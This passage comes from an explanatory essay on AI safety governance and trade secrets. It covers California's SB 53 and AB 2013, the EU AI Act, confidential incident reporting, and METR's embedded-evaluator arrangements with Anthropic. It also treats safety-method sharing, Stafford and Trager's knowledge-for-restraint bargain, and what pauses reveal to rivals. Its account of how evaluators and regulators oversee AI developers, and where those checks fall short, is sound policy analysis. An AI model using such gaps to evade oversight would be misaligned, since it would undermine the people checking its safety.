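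The exception is reasonable, because without it a safety report could disclose a training method or help someone attack the model. But the company decides what to remove, and a reader can't tell whether the missing passage contains a harmless engineering detail or the main reason to doubt the company's conclusion. State lawyers could demand the original in an investigation, but they would first need a reason to open one.

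California's AB 2013, which has applied since the same date, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary must cover a dozen subjects, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was and how the developer cleaned it. These are details of the developer's methods, and the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its property without compensation and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI hadn't described its supposed secrets specifically enough.

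That decision didn't settle whether a state may force a company to publish a genuine trade secret. Rivals also haven't necessarily learned much, because AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. A developer can state that it used public web pages and licensed text without revealing which pages it discarded, which may be the valuable part. The law is more useful to people who want to know whether a model was trained on their work than to people judging the model's dangers.

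Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but they give the more sensitive details of the model's design, training process and computing power to the EU's AI Office only if it asks. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

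The EU's approach protects secrets better than AB 2013 and gives an overseer more information than SB 53's public reports do. But the public has to trust the AI Office to understand what it receives and act on it, because outsiders can't check its reasoning against the confidential documents.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

SB 53 also requires confidential reports to the state, which cover some of what its public reports omit. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report serious safety incidents. These submissions are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized totals of incidents.

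Here the state learns about risks from unreleased systems, while rivals should learn almost nothing. Since the developer need not describe its training methods, a leak would mostly expose information about capabilities. A leak could come from hacking, a careless official or someone who leaves the government for a competitor. The office may also share reports with other parts of government after considering the risk to trade secrets, and each recipient is another possible source of leaks.

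This channel's weakness is that the company writes the summary, and officials who have never seen the system may not know what to ask. Three months is also a long gap between reports, because methods that improve threefold a year get about 32% better in that time.

A confidential report also does nothing to reassure competitors. If Anthropic told only California that it had slowed down, OpenAI would still have to guess whether it had. A regulator could partly solve this by publishing its conclusion without the evidence, for example that no developer had exceeded an agreed limit on training. Rivals would learn that every company was complying, but not how close each had come to the limit. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets up anything like this.

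### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can check its claims more thoroughly than a regulator who only reads reports. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies embed such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month also mentions outside evaluators, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord's steps are voluntary.

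METR had already tried a more limited version. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The four competitors therefore let the same outsider see systems they hadn't necessarily shown each other.

METR also told readers whether redactions mattered without revealing what they concealed. It stated that, except where noted, no company had withheld further information important to the report's conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on evidence readers couldn't see. SB 53 could likewise have an independent reader check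 each redaction.

Anthropic's newer plan goes further. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. METR will publish an analysis of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few predefined categories.

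These terms mostly separate the two kinds of information. METR learns much about what the models can do and how Anthropic manages them, while one important kind of information about methods stays secret. But METR's evaluators could still pick up other methods by talking with Anthropic's staff or watching how a model is trained. These methods could reach a rival if an evaluator later took a job there or unintentionally used them when advising another company. An organization that evaluates models for several laboratories learns more about common dangers, but it also becomes a more attractive target for spies.

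The published reports won't bypass rivals entirely, because rivals can read METR's account of how dangerous Anthropic's models are. In the 2013 model, this could make a close race worse, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it could help sustain mutual restraint. One compromise would be to publish findings on safety problems and compliance promptly but delay precise capability scores.

Independence may be the bigger problem. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, and Accenture doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work,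 which would avoid this conflict of interest but depend on donors.

OpenAI was further behind. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It had also just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties.

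That fear would weaken even a generous access agreement, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. A clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both employees and legitimate secrets.

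Access also can't fix the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. An embedded evaluator can discover that a company has hidden or ignored evidence of danger, but may not be able to show that a system is safe.

### Sharing safety methods and keeping the rest

A laboratory can also give safety methods directly to its rivals while keeping its capability methods secret. In the 2013 model, a leader has little reason to do this, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a more realistic situation in which the follower keeps developing after the leader has succeeded. The follower's system can also cause a catastrophe, and the risk depends on how much the follower knows about safety. A leader that kept its safety research secret could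 win the race and still be harmed by its rival's accident.

The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that both sides benefited from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without exposing sensitive information about the weapons.

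More complex safety technology is harder to share. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* argues that it often depends on practical know-how, and that scientists can pass this on without revealing secrets only if they have built trust by working closely together. A filter for dangerous requests might resemble the early nuclear safety devices, since a developer can explain it in a document. Methods for training a model to behave well may be harder to share, because they are mixed up with the rest of the training recipe.

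Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its responses, made language models easier to control and much more useful. A laboratory that shared such a method today would be giving away part of its product. Laboratories do publish much of their safety research, but they choose what to release, so sharing it is mainly voluntary.

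Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas in which rival countries might cooperate. The table summarizes what they might give away.

| Area | Example | What cooperation could reveal or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data-center security; a backdoor that lets a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, if the protocol only sets down what both sides know |
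| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | Details of existing national systems; tools that also speed up ordinary AI research |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Ways to get better performance from a model; secrets about weapons or cyber defenses |

They judge the first two areas easier than the others. Evaluations are risky partly because testing a model well means finding the most it can do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, so a country that shared such a technique for testing would also have helped its rival build better systems.

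Verification looks promising because it can confirm a specific claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people to find flaws, so that neither side can easily hide a backdoor. They caution that methods for verifying computing power use are still at an early stage. They also compare the risks of cooperation without estimating its benefits, so their ranking doesn't show where cooperation would reduce danger most.

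### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could offer more than safety methods to a rival that gave up the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

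In the model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge, and one begins with a lead. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that develops it first and a lasting loss to the other.

In this bargain, the laggard stops researching, and in return the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The gap between them therefore stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

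The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state experiments and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

Paying the laggard in cash wouldn't work as well. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in installments, the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the deal.

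Whether the bargain holds depends on the value of ordinary AI advances and on the gap between the states:

- If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.
- If they are worth somewhat more, even a distant laggard would keep researching. The leader may still share knowledge with it to prevent accidents.
- If they are worth more still, the bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too close prefers to race, and a leader that is too far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries.
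- If they are worth too much, no gap works.

A numerical example from Stafford and Trager shows why the leader might refuse. Each basic discovery is worth 0.9 per period, split between the states if both have it. Withholding one discovery therefore gives the leader an extra 0.45 per period, or about 8.6 in total at the model's discount rate. Breaking the deal restarts the race, and the laggard's accidents then reduce the leader's payoff by about 2.7 in total. The leader therefore shares only if it also fears losing the race, which would leave it 5 per period worse off than winning. In this example, the laggard refuses the deal if it is one discovery behind, both states accept if the gap is two, and the leader refuses if it is three or more.

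Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because a leader with more to lose will accept the deal even when the gap is larger. In the 2013 model, which doesn't allow agreements, raising enmity never makes a race safer.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring. They argue that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which reduces its gain from cheating. This argument is less convincing for today's laboratories, because they can use a secret model to speed up their own research without selling it. Embedded evaluators would help by checking whether the leader had shared what it promised.

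The nuclear treaty is encouraging but imperfect evidence. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Military alliances also helped keep that number low, and critics worry that civilian assistance spread weapons technology. That problem would be worse for an AI bargain, because the same training method can improve a medical assistant and a cyberweapon. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest avoiding this by sharing all research completed before a certain date.

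No two AI rivals have made such a deal, but similar ideas keep appearing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes several proposals based on the nuclear system, including one by Robinson (2025) for a United Nations agency that would start with talks between the United States and China and begin work by 2028.

### What rivals can infer from a pause

Even if an overseer keeps everything confidential, rivals can watch what a company does. If the company suddenly pauses training or delays a release, they may conclude that it has built something powerful. Safety measures would then reveal the capabilities that confidentiality was supposed to hide, and a company might skip a necessary pause to avoid alarming its competitors.

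This danger is real, but a pause is usually an ambiguous signal. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a dangerous advance. The rival expects the company to pause 60% of the time after such an advance and 20% of the time without one, because pauses can also follow security incidents, technical faults or legal trouble. Seeing a pause would raise the rival's estimate significantly, to 43%, but the rival would still think the company probably hasn't made a dangerous advance.

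Routine pauses would be a weaker signal. If the company paused 50% of the time without an advance, the estimate would rise only to 23%. If every developer had to stop for the same tests at the same stage of training, a scheduled pause would reveal nothing about what those tests found. A regulator could also set a standard review period long enough to fix most problems, so that only an unusually serious problem would cause a visible delay. The drawback is that some harmless models would wait longer than necessary.

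Announcing the length of a pause can reveal more than the pause itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at its rival's present level from how long the leader could stop now and still stay ahead. The two can differ if the rival is progressing faster or slower than the leader did. A leader that promises to stop for three months may suggest it thinks no rival will overtake it in that time. It could avoid this by committing to conditions for restarting instead of a length of time, and letting an evaluator confirm when it has met them.

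A company that pauses development will sometimes want its rivals to know. The pause shows that the company may have a dangerous system, but also that it has stopped advancing, which competitors need to know if they want to slow down. An evaluator could confirm that the pause is real without revealing what prompted it. Rivals would still speculate about the cause, but they would have less reason to suspect that the company was racing in secret.
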